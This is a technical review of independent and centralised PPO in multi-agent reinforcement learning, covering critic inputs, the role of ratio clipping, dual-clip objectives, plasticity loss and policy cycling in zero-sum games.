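Early studies disagreed about whether the critic should see global information. On the corridor map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues listed a win rate of 80% for IPPO and 0% for MAPPO. Yu and colleagues later reported 98.4% for IPPO and 100% for MAPPO. The 0% figure came from an anonymous 2020 manuscript, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also built their own centralised critic, which did substantially worse than IPPO on several hard maps.

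Much of the disagreement seems to come from the centralised critic's input. StarCraft's built-in global state includes every unit's health and distance from the centre of the map, but not which agent the critic is evaluating, how far that agent is from the others or which actions it can take. A critic that receives only this state gives every agent the same value. IPPO's local critic receives less information about the battle, but its input includes the details specific to its own agent.

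Yu and colleagues tried several inputs. The global state alone did worse on the harder maps. Joining all the agents' observations also worked poorly, particularly for large teams, because the input became very long. Combining the global state with the agent's own observation worked well, and removing repeated information helped further on a few maps.

*Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods* (Hu, Hu and Liao, 2022) tested MAPPO without the agent-specific information. The table lists its results beside earlier ones from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (the 2020 columns) and Yu and colleagues (the 2021 columns). All figures are median win rates in percent against the built-in AI.

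| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO with local and global input, 2021 | MAPPO with global input only, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 3 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 15 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 56 |
| 5m vs 6m | – | – | 87.5 | 89.1 | 25 |
| 27m vs 30m | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 | 98 |

On the first four maps, MAPPO did far worse without the agent-specific information. On 27m vs 30m, it did slightly better without it, and both versions beat IPPO by a wide margin. Differences in network design and other settings must also have mattered, because IPPO's win rate on corridor rose from 80% to 98.4% between the two studies even though its critic remained local.

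A purely global critic may have problems besides missing information. Hu and colleagues gave their critic no agent-specific features but added different random noise to its input for each agent. MAPPO then won 100% of games on corridor and 91% on 6h vs 8z. They argue that a single advantage estimate for the whole team gives agents credit for rewards they did nothing to earn, for example when a distant teammate scores. They think the noise keeps policies from overfitting to these errors. They tuned the amount of noise separately for each map, which may account for some of the improvement.

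A centralised critic is most useful when it has information that the agents lack. In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic the player's own cards as input, which are hidden from the player. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Players | IPPO | MAPPO | MAPPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 | 2.29 |

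The growing gap suggests that a centralised critic matters more in larger groups. But larger groups also have more policies changing at once, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from that.

Results from 2026 are still mixed. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for multi-agent learning, IPPO and MAPPO both did well in most scenarios, and IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) compared them on a cooperative task of redistributing resources fairly across a network of centres. Over the last 100 of 30,000 training episodes, MAPPO's average reward was −5.68, compared with −17.81 for IPPO. MAPPO's overall service level was 16.2% higher, and its gap in service between centres was 14.1% smaller.

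### Does clipping work by limiting non-stationarity?

Schroeder de Witt et al. and Yu et al. both hypothesise that clipping helps by limiting non-stationarity. In a 2021 summary of their work, Yu et al. write only that clipping "may control the non-stationarity problem", and they leave competitive games to future research.

Clipping also helps when no other agent is learning. In the original PPO experiments on simulated robots, a single agent did far worse without it. An agent that takes many gradient steps on one batch relies on advantages estimated for its old policy, and these become less accurate as its policy changes. Clipping can reduce this problem with or without other learners.

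*JointPPO* (Liu and Liu, 2024) comes close to testing this on StarCraft. It trained a whole team as a single learner. One network chose each unit's action in turn, given the actions already chosen, and PPO clipped the probability ratio for the combined action. With no other learners and the built-in AI as the enemy, the environment did not change during training. On MMM2, larger clipping ranges still led to lower win rates, and training with five epochs and an ε of 0.2 was unstable.

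With this single learner, more epochs raised the win rate up to a point, beyond which training collapsed. Yu and colleagues found that 15 epochs hurt teams of separate learners on the same map. Reusing data may do more harm when teammates are changing, but the two methods also differ in their networks and in what each unit can see.

The learning-rate test by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also counts somewhat against the hypothesis. A lower learning rate makes every teammate change more slowly, so if slow change were all that mattered, it should have given the unclipped team much of the benefit of clipping. The harm may still have come from a few very large changes, which clipping would target more directly.

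The best evidence for the hypothesis is Sun and colleagues' finding that loose clipping hurt large teams most. The hypothesis predicts this because more teammates means more policies changing at once. But the large teams also played on different maps, so this was not a controlled test of team size.

The benchmarks may also require less coordination than their names suggest. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 cooperative scenarios, including StarCraft-style battles, Hanabi and a cooking game. Agents needed memory to earn high returns in only 43% of them. In the rest, they could do well by reacting to what they currently saw. Tessera and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that some policies can win on many of the original StarCraft maps while ignoring their observations. An agent that can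 succeed with a fixed routine has less need to adapt as its teammates change, so good results on such maps are weak evidence that IPPO copes with non-stationarity.

#### A test that would separate the explanations

A direct test could start with a partly trained team in which each agent has its own network. One agent would keep learning while its teammates were either frozen or learning too. Researchers would run both conditions with and without clipping for that agent, using the same amount of data per update.

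| | Teammates frozen | Teammates learning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent clipped | A | B |
| Agent unclipped | C | D |

Removing clipping lowers performance by A − C with frozen teammates and by B − D with learning ones. If the two drops were equal, clipping would mainly be helping the agent cope with its own outdated data. If B − D were clearly larger, changing teammates would explain part of clipping's benefit.

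The learning teammates should keep their own clipping throughout, because removing it tests a separate prediction. If the hypothesis is right, an agent benefits from its teammates' small policy updates, so removing only their clipping should make learning harder for the agent. But unclipped teammates might also play worse. Researchers could check for this by training the agent with frozen copies of them.

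An example from Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows the kind of result that would support the hypothesis. Three agents each get a noisy reading of a hidden number and multiply it by a factor of their own. The team's guess is the average of the three results, and the agents share a penalty for its squared error. If both teammates use the factor $K$, an agent's best factor is

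$$2 - \tfrac{4}{3}K$$

The best common factor is 6/7, or about 0.86. If all three agents start at 0 and keep switching to their best factors at the same time, the factors go to 2, then −0.67, then 2.89, each a third farther from 6/7 than the one before. Every agent corrects for the whole team's error, so together they overcorrect. Nekoei and colleagues prove that the factors converge if the agents take turns.

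Smaller steps also solve the problem. If each agent moves only halfway to its best factor, the team goes from 0 to 1, then 0.83, then 0.86. If its teammates were frozen, an agent could jump straight to its best factor, and moving halfway would only slow it down. Limiting the step therefore helps in this example only when the teammates are learning too. The agents calculate exact best responses, so the example leaves out the problem of outdated data, which clipping also addresses in PPO.

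None of the studies discussed here ran the four-way test. The closest is an experiment by Nekoei and colleagues on 12 cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles and a simulated warehouse. They compared three ways of training with PPO:

- All agents learn at the same rate, as in IPPO.
- One agent learns at a time while the others stay frozen.
- One agent learns quickly while the others learn slowly, and the agents take turns in the fast role.

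The third method did best on most tasks. Its advantage over IPPO is consistent with the idea that agents learn more easily when their teammates change more slowly. Freezing the teammates removes this source of non-stationarity completely, but then only one agent learns at a time. The experiment varied learning rates rather than clipping, so it supports the idea but doesn't show that clipping works this way.

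## Where the clip fails to control the update

The bounds on non-stationarity assume that every probability ratio stays inside the clipping range, but a gradient step taken for one sample can push another sample's ratio outside it. Clipping can also be too strict. If an action's probability has fallen close to zero, it can rise again only slowly, which matters when an opponent changes strategy and the action becomes good again.

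### How ratios leave the clipping range

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so a gradient step for one sample also changes the policy in other situations. Suppose a policy with a single weight $w$ chooses whether to attack in two situations. The probability of attacking is $1/(1+e^{-w})$ in situation A and $1/(1+e^{-3w})$ in situation B. At $w = 0$, both are 0.5. The batch contains one attack in each situation, both with positive advantages, and ε is 0.2.

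Both samples push $w$ up. In B, the probability of attacking reaches 0.6 when $w$ is about 0.135, and the gradient from B's sample disappears. In A, the probability is still 0.53, so A's sample keeps pushing $w$ up until it is about 0.405. By then the probability of attacking in B is 0.77, a ratio of 1.54. The objective has no gradient to reduce this ratio, because the term for a positive advantage is flat above 1.2.

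Extra epochs give this process more time. A single large gradient step can also overshoot the limit. Optimisers with momentum, such as Adam, keep moving the weights for a few steps after a gradient has vanished.

Sun and colleagues measured how far probability ratios moved outside the clip range in a team of five StarCraft agents with shared weights, all learning together against the game's built-in AI. Ratios reached about 1.6 with ε at 0.3 and could exceed 1.2 with ε at 0.1. The range of ratios widened with more epochs, though more slowly when ε was small. The worst-case bound on an agent's value no longer holds when ratios leave the clip range, although the small average distances measured at ε = 0.1 suggest that the policy as a whole had not moved far.

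Larger departures have occurred with a single agent. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with ε at 0.1, the best of the settings they compared, and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. The ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. For a discrete action, such as playing a card, a ratio of 4.48 would raise a probability of 0.2 to almost 0.9 in one update. The robot's actions are continuous, so its ratios compare probability densities, which can change greatly when a narrow distribution shifts a little. These ratios are therefore not directly comparable with the StarCraft figures.

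### Stopping early

If extra passes over the data carry the policy too far, one remedy is to measure how far it has moved and stop. Sun, Kurin and colleagues remove the clip altogether and, after each pass, compute the average distance of the ratios from 1 over the $M$ samples. They discard the rest of the planned passes once

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} |\rho_t - 1| > 0.25$$

This average estimates twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies, so the threshold corresponds to an average distance of about 0.125. Clipping at ε = 0.2 would keep the distance to 0.1 if every ratio stayed in range. The two limits are similar, but the stopping rule responds to the measured change in the policy. That change can still exceed the threshold during the last pass, and because the rule uses an average, it permits large changes in a few situations.

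On four simulated robot tasks, the unclipped method with early stopping beat ordinary PPO by a large margin. Keeping the clip and stopping when the estimated KL divergence grew too large also improved PPO substantially on several tasks. But on the four-legged robot, PPO with ten parallel workers did better than early stopping with one worker.

These results help explain why removing the clip did so much harm in the original PPO experiments and in StarCraft. In both cases, researchers removed the limit on the policy update without a comparable replacement. Policy updates seem to need some limit, though not necessarily the clip.

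The robot tasks had only one learner. Sun and colleagues suggest early stopping for teams but leave it to future work. Early stopping would also be easy to use against an opponent, because each agent needs only its own old and new action probabilities.

### Bad actions with very large ratios

Ordinary clipping sets no lower limit on PPO's term when an action has a negative advantage and its ratio is above $1-\varepsilon$. The term is then $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, which keeps falling as the ratio grows. If the action's probability was 0.01 when it was sampled and is 0.5 now, the ratio is 50. With an advantage of −1, the term is −50. The sample's gradient is then 50 times as large as that of a similar sample with a ratio of 1, so a few such samples can dominate a batch.

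In the basic IPPO loop, every ratio starts at 1, so a ratio this large would need extreme leakage. Such a ratio is more likely in large systems that collect games and update the policy at the same time, because some of the data comes from much older policies.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training agents for one-on-one matches in Honor of Kings, a mobile battle game. Their agents learned by self-play with a zero-sum reward. For negative advantages, their "dual-clip" objective adds a floor:

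$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_t\big),\; c\,\hat{A}_t\Big)$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and $c$ to 3. The table shows the effect for an advantage of −1.

| Ratio | Standard term | Gradient | Dual-clip term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.8 | none | −0.8 | none |
| 1.3 | −1.3 | downward | −1.3 | downward |
| 2.5 | −2.5 | downward | −2.5 | downward |
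| 50 | −50 | downward, very strong | −3 | none |

If an action has become 50 times more likely and turned out badly, the policy should correct it, but the floor in dual clipping stops this sample from pushing the action's probability down. The correction has to come from newer data, in which the action's ratio is closer to 1.

The resulting agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against skilled human players. This is weak evidence that dual clipping helped, because the experiments that removed parts of the system left it in place. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up on five-a-side matches, tested dual clipping and found that it raised the agents' Elo rating, a measure of strength calculated from match results. The paper attributes the gain to steadier training, but shows the gain only in a plot.

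Poker provides actual numbers. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaHoldem*, trained an agent for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the strongest of its own past versions. Their "trinal-clip" objective has a policy part and a critic part. For negative advantages, the policy part is

$$\text{clip}\big(\rho_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon),\; \delta_1\big)\,\hat{A}_t$$

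with $\delta_1 = 3$. This looks new, but it gives the same values as dual clipping with $c = 3$: a ratio of 0.7 becomes 0.8, 1.3 stays as it is, and 50 becomes 3. The real addition is in the critic's loss,

$$\big(\text{clip}(R_t, -\delta_2, \delta_3) - V(s_t)\big)^2$$

where $R_t$ is the return, $\delta_2$ is the number of chips the player has put in and $\delta_3$ is the number the opponent has put in. Poker returns vary a great deal, partly because opponents bluff, and these limits keep the critic from chasing extreme results.

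With everything else unchanged, the agent's Elo rating was 1257 with the standard PPO loss, 1308 with dual clipping and 1597 with the three-way clip. On the usual Elo scale, dual clipping's 51-point lead over the standard loss corresponds to an expected score of about 57%, and the three-way clip's 289-point lead over dual clipping to about 84%. Dual clipping and the three-way clip have equivalent policy parts, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the critic. Zhao and colleagues report one rating per version, with no margin of error, so the small gain from dual clipping may be noise. Elo also measures strength against a particular pool of players, so these ratings don't show that the final policy became harder to exploit.

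### Slow recovery of abandoned actions

The opposite problem arises when clipping does hold. A limit on the ratio is a limit on relative change, so the allowed increase shrinks with the action's probability. At ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one update, whereas an action with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. If every ratio stays at or below 1.2, the rare action needs $n$ updates to pass 0.5, where

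$$0.001 \times 1.2^n > 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{\ln 500}{\ln 1.2} \approx 34.1$$

It therefore needs at least 35.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player has nearly abandoned rock because its opponent kept playing paper. The opponent then starts to favour scissors, so rock becomes the best reply. If the opponent already played scissors 20% of the time, it can raise that above 60% in seven updates. The player needs 35 updates to bring rock back to 50%, and it can keep losing in the meantime. Switching to a different training opponent would change the strategy the player faces even more abruptly.

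Thirty-five updates is the best case, in which every batch raises the probability of rock as far as the clip allows. At a probability of 0.001, a batch with 1,000 decisions in the relevant situation contains rock once on average, and about 37% of such batches don't contain it at all. Entropy bonuses are one way to stop actions from becoming so rare.

Leakage can occasionally speed up recovery. Suppose there are only two actions, and the common one, which has probability 0.999, begins to lose. The critic initially keeps predicting the old return, so the common action gets negative advantages. PPO can then cut that action's probability to 80% of its old value. This raises the other action's probability to about 0.2 in a single update, even if the agent never tried that action. The effect fades once the critic learns to expect losses, and it is weaker in implementations that shift each batch's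 advantages to average zero.

#### Wider limits for rare actions

Most recent work on this problem is about fine-tuning language models, where an action is the choice of the next word or word fragment and thousands of possible choices have tiny probabilities. That setting has a single learner and no opponent.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a larger ε is not enough. With ε at 0.2, an action with probability 0.08 can gain at most 0.016. Letting it gain 0.4 would require an ε of about 5, which would place no upper limit on an action already at 0.8. A common compromise is to raise only the upper limit on the probability ratio, for example from 1.2 to 1.28, which would reduce the minimum of 35 updates to 26.

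BandPO instead limits how far the whole distribution may move and uses that limit to calculate the highest and lowest ratio allowed for each action. Rare actions get a much wider range than common ones. BandPO consistently beat standard clipping on mathematics problems with three language models, and its policies kept more of their randomness. *DCPO* (2025) also makes the clipping range depend on an action's probability.

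*Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) limits how much an action's probability itself can change per update, for instance to 0.1. An action with probability 0.001 could then pass 0.5 in five updates. The method scored 0.869 on a set of mathematics problems, against 0.858 for ratio clipping, a difference no larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.011.

The idea may be more useful in games than these scores suggest. Raising one rare action by 0.1, and lowering the others to make room, changes the policy by a total variation distance of 0.1, which is the most that ordinary clipping allows at ε = 0.2 when it works as intended. So an agent could bring back an abandoned action much faster without increasing the worst-case change its opponent faces per update. This inference from the arithmetic still needs to be tested against a learning opponent.

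### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Wider clipping ranges do not solve the sampling problem. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace it to the last step of the policy network. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by making each proportional to $e^{y(a)}$. If the agent could adjust each logit $y(a)$ directly, an ordinary policy gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ would change it by

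$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[u(a) - \bar{u}\big]$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and $\bar{u}$ is the policy's average payoff. The factor $\pi(a)$ makes the step tiny for a rare action, however good the action has become. In PPO this factor comes from sampling: each sample of a rare action gives a full-sized push, but there are very few of them.

Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) removes the factor and changes the logit by

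$$\eta\,\big[u(a) - \bar{u}\big]$$

Suppose a policy plays an action with probability 0.001, and that action always wins 1 while the only other action always loses 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, the ordinary gradient takes about 1,270 steps to raise the good action's probability above 0.5, while NeuRD takes 18.

Hennes and colleagues first tested the problem in matching pennies, where the learner wins if its coin matches the opponent's. A scripted opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, how much less the learner earned than it would have by playing the best single action throughout the game. The policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with a learning rate tuned for each game length. When they added a third action that always lost, its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. NeuRD's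 regret stayed roughly constant.

The useless third action does so much damage because, after the switch, heads loses every round too. Neither action is then much worse than the policy's average, so updates do little to lower their probabilities, and tails is played too rarely for its probability to rise quickly.

Other experiments trained both players in several zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that changed every 1,000 iterations, NeuRD moved closer to equilibrium in each phase, while the policy gradient stalled. These results are for the average of all the policies over training, which IPPO does not normally keep.

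The tests with neural networks used two small poker games and a bidding card game. The rewards changed sign twice during training, so good actions became bad and then good again. Each method used entropy regularisation, tuned separately, to help the current policy settle. Over 40 random starts, NeuRD converged faster in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium. It was also less sensitive to the amount of regularisation.

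The comparison was with a plain policy gradient, so it does not show that NeuRD would beat PPO, which takes several steps per batch and whose optimiser usually rescales small gradients. Adding NeuRD to IPPO would also take more than a one-line change, because NeuRD needs a value for every action, including those the agent did not try, and IPPO's critic estimates only the value of the situation.

An agent without such a critic can divide the result of each sampled action by the action's probability, but this multiplies the result of an action with probability 0.001 by 1,000. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division makes NeuRD's updates noisier than those of the ordinary gradient, and proposes a capped correction that falls between the two methods.

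NeuRD can also push an action's probability closer to zero. The gap between its logits keeps growing for as long as one action stays better, so an action that does worse for a long time may have to do better for equally long to recover. Hennes and colleagues block updates that would take a logit outside a fixed range, mainly to avoid numerical problems, but this also keeps actions recoverable. With two actions and logits between −2 and 2, neither probability can fall below about 1.8%.

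### When the network stops learning

An agent may also fail to adapt because its network can no longer learn well, a problem known as loss of plasticity. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in PPO agents that played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. Each agent was the only learner and the rules stayed fixed, but the data still changed during training because a better policy reaches new situations and earns different returns.

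They tracked the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer, which serve as its summary of each situation. The number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in those outputs fell in five of six Atari games and seven of eight robot set-ups. The network also became worse at learning an unrelated target with a fixed amount of training. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks.

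The collapse happened sooner with more epochs per batch. Moalla and colleagues changed the number of epochs to vary the effects of non-stationarity, but extra epochs also mean more gradient steps on the same data, so this does not isolate the effect of a changing environment. With long enough training, collapse happened at every number of epochs they tried.

In a collapsed network, most neurons in the last hidden layer output zero regardless of the agent's observation. The policy then gives nearly equal probabilities to all actions in every situation. This makes its entropy high, so someone monitoring only entropy could mistake the collapse for healthy exploration.

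Clipping did not prevent any of this, and it became less effective as the network's summaries deteriorated. This may be because, as in the example with one shared weight, a step taken for one situation can change the policy in another, even after clipping has removed the second situation's own gradient. The effect grows as the network's summaries of the two situations become more alike. Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising changes in the last hidden layer, which limits movement inside the network as well as in its output probabilities.

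Later studies found similar failures when the environment itself changed, again with a single agent:

- In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), a PPO agent cycled through four simplified Atari games and gradually lost its ability to learn. A different optimiser, AdamO, preserved it.
- *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained PPO to control video streaming as the available bandwidth shifted. The number of inactive neurons kept growing, and few of them recovered.
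- In *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard PPO policy for hovering a drone in wind collapsed after 10 million steps. Versions that penalised large weights did not.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that PPO collapses sooner when the environment changes. This is a reason to expect trouble in IPPO, where each agent's environment also changes as the other agents learn. But unlike bandwidth or wind, an opponent can learn to exploit a policy that has stopped adapting.

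In a competitive game, researchers could easily confuse a damaged network with a healthy one that takes useful actions too rarely. They could tell the two apart by freezing the opponent and resetting only the last layer of the agent's policy network, so that all actions become about equally likely again. If the agent then quickly learns a good reply, the problem was probably that useful actions were too rare. If it still learns much more slowly than a new network, the damage is probably in the earlier layers.

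## Why small steps still cycle in zero-sum games

Two IPPO agents can keep circling the equilibrium of a zero-sum game even when clipping keeps their policy updates small and neither network degrades. Smaller steps only make the policies move more slowly along much the same path.

### PPO as a multiplicative-weights update

Clipped PPO is hard to analyse, so most of the theory concerns a simpler relative. Suppose a game has only one situation, and the agent knows the advantage $A(a)$ of every action against the opponent's current policy. It picks the new policy $\pi'$ that maximises

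$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,A(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term favours good actions, and the second penalises distance from the old policy $\pi$. A larger step size $\eta$ weakens the penalty. The exact solution is

$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{\eta A(a)}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{\eta A(b)}}$$

This is the multiplicative-weights update. It multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Using payoffs instead of advantages gives the same result, because an advantage is the payoff minus an average that is the same for every action, and rescaling cancels that average.

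Schulman and colleagues tested a KL-penalised version of PPO as well as the clipped one. Their penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty that yields multiplicative weights, but the two directions nearly agree for small steps. Multiplicative weights is therefore an idealised form of KL-penalised PPO, with exact advantages and no parameters shared between situations.

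Researchers who train competing agents often use the clipped objective instead, as in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). A multiplicative-weights step shrinks as the advantages shrink, so a policy near equilibrium barely moves. But the clipped objective, if fully optimised, pushes an action with even a tiny positive advantage up to a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$. Real training usually stops short of this because it takes only a few gradient steps. It also uses noisy samples and changes the policy in many situations at once. The theorems below are therefore a guide to what clipped PPO may do, but they don't prove anything about it directly.

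### Matching pennies by hand

In matching pennies, two players, row and column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from column if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

Suppose row shows heads with probability $p = 0.6$ and column with probability $q = 0.5$. Both then update at once with $\eta = 0.1$. Row earns 0 on average from either side of the coin, so its policy stays the same. Column earns $1 - 2p = -0.2$ from heads and $0.2$ from tails, so its probability of heads falls to

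$$q' = \frac{0.5\,e^{-0.02}}{0.5\,e^{-0.02} + 0.5\,e^{0.02}} \approx 0.490$$

The usual measure of distance here is the KL divergence of each player's policy from equilibrium, summed over the players, as in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021). For matching pennies it is

$$D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln[4p(1-p)] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln[4q(1-q)]$$

Before the update, the row player contributes 0.0204 to $D$ and the column player contributes 0. Afterwards, the column player contributes 0.0002, so $D$ rises to 0.0206. The column player's update was a sensible reply, but it moved the pair slightly farther from equilibrium.

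Column now favours tails, so row begins to show heads less often. Once row's probability of heads falls below 0.5, column moves back towards heads, and row eventually follows. When row returns to its highest probability of heads, the players have completed one cycle. The table compares two step sizes from the same starting point.

| | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Column's probability of heads after one step | 0.490 | 0.495 |
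| Rise in $D$ in the first step | 0.00020 | 0.00005 |
| Steps in the first lap | about 64 | about 127 |
| $D$ after one lap | about 0.038 | about 0.028 |
| Row's highest probability of heads after one lap | about 63.5% | about 61.6% |

Halving the step cuts the first rise to a quarter, but a lap takes twice as many steps. The reason is easiest to see in the log-odds of heads, $a = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which are both 0 at equilibrium. Near equilibrium, one update is approximately

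$$a' = a + \eta b, \qquad b' = b - \eta a$$

Each step rotates the point $(a, b)$ around the origin by about $\eta$ radians, so a full rotation takes about $2\pi/\eta$ steps. Each step also multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1+\eta^2$. Since $D$ is about an eighth of that squared distance, it grows by about 1% per step at $\eta = 0.1$ and by 0.25% at $\eta = 0.05$.

A very small step can make training look stable. At $\eta = 0.01$, the pair completes about one and a half laps in 1,000 updates, and $D$ rises by only about 10%. But since $D$ hasn't fallen, the training has brought the pair no closer to equilibrium.

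Clipping would not have prevented the spiral. At $\eta = 0.05$, every probability ratio stays between about 0.90 and 1.11, whatever the two policies are, so a clip at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would never take effect. If the column player instead fully optimised the clipped objective at the start, it would cut its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.4, and $D$ would double to 0.0408 in a single update.

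### The drift towards extreme policies

The policies drift outward because they update in discrete steps. In replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, $D$ stays constant and the policies move around closed loops. Smaller steps bring training closer to these loops, which don't lead to equilibrium either.

Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* gives upper and lower bounds on the drift. Let $V$ be the sum over players of the variance of $e^{\eta u(a)}$ across each player's actions, where $u(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$. If both players use the same step size, each update raises $D$ by at least $V/4$ and at most $V$. In the first step of the example, $V$ is 0.0004, so $D$ must rise by between 0.0001 and 0.0004. It rose by 0.0002. For small steps, $V$ is proportional to $\eta^2$. The proof assumes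 payoffs between −1 and 1, a step size of at most ¼ and an equilibrium that uses every action.

Under the same assumptions, Cheung proves that the policies approach the boundary, where some action has probability zero. For any positive threshold, there is a time after which some player always has an action with probability below it, though not necessarily the same action throughout. If the equilibrium is unique and the step is small enough, at least two action probabilities keep falling below any such threshold and then recovering to a fixed level. An IPPO agent might never make that recovery, because it would hardly ever sample the rare action.

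Bailey and Piliouras (2018) independently proved, in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, that the KL divergence does not fall in games whose equilibrium uses every action. The players still drift away from equilibrium if their step sizes differ from each other or decrease over time, and under related algorithms such as gradient descent. If no equilibrium uses an action, the players correctly abandon it, but they then drift away from equilibrium among the remaining actions.

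Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, show that the path is also chaotic when tracked by each action's cumulative payoff, which determines the player's policy. Two almost identical starting points separate exponentially fast, and their distance doubles within a number of updates at most of order $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In matching pennies, a small patch of starting log-odds near equilibrium grows in area by a factor of about $1+\eta^2$ per update. Halving the step size therefore keeps the path predictable for about four times as many updates.

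### Cycling in experiments

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï et al., 2020) reports direct observations of cycling in clipped PPO. The agent played ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and could see the moves from the previous three rounds. Its opponent was always the latest copy of itself, so both sides changed with every update. Training used a clipping range of 0.2, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and ten epochs per batch.

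Hernandez and colleagues saved the policy after each of 100 updates and played every saved policy against every other. Each policy tended to beat its predecessor, but almost all alternated between winning and losing against policies from other stages of training. They also computed an equilibrium of the game in which a player's only choice is which saved policy to use. Many policies shared the highest weight in this equilibrium, about 3% each. If training had kept improving the agent, the equilibrium would have favoured the latest policies.

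The published results come from one training run, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as typical. The win rate for each pairing comes from only 30 games, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The alternating pattern across thousands of pairings is more convincing than any single win rate. The experiment did not vary the clipping range $\varepsilon$, so it shows that clipped PPO can cycle at the usual setting but not how the cycle depends on $\varepsilon$. When the agent trained against opponents drawn evenly from its whole history, the cycle disappeared.

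Prajapat and colleagues tested another small-step method by training two independent learners with trust-region updates like those of TRPO. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the policies diverged until an opponent could exploit them by always playing the same action. The learners also diverged, at every trust-region size tried, in a game where each player drew a number from a normal distribution and the payoff was the product of the two numbers. A version of the method that accounts for the opponent's likely step converged in all three games.

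Sampling noise is enough to start the drift away from equilibrium. In *NashDreamer* (2026), two learners using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, began exactly at the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. They would have stayed there with exact payoffs, but with sampled games they moved away in every run, and a much larger entropy bonus only slowed them. *GARIP* (2026) reported a NashConv of 1.999 after 5,000 steps of self-play with gradient ascent in the same game. The maximum is 2, so the final policies were almost as exploitable as possible.

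### The average policy and the last one

A pair of policies can circle an equilibrium while its average over time approaches it. In matching pennies, column's log-odds of heads change at each step by $-2\eta(2p-1)$. They fall whenever row shows heads more than half the time and rise whenever it shows heads less. Adding up $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(2p_t - 1) = \frac{b_0 - b_T}{2\eta T}$$

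After one full cycle, $b$ is back near its starting value, so the row player's average probability of heads over that cycle is close to 0.5. Over longer periods, the average approaches 0.5 as long as $b$ grows more slowly than $T$, even if the swings keep widening.

The general argument uses each player's regret, its total shortfall against its best single action. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game adopt their average policies, the amounts each could gain by switching alone to a best response add up to the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds, $T$. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends this classic result to networks of such games. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average policies approach equilibrium.

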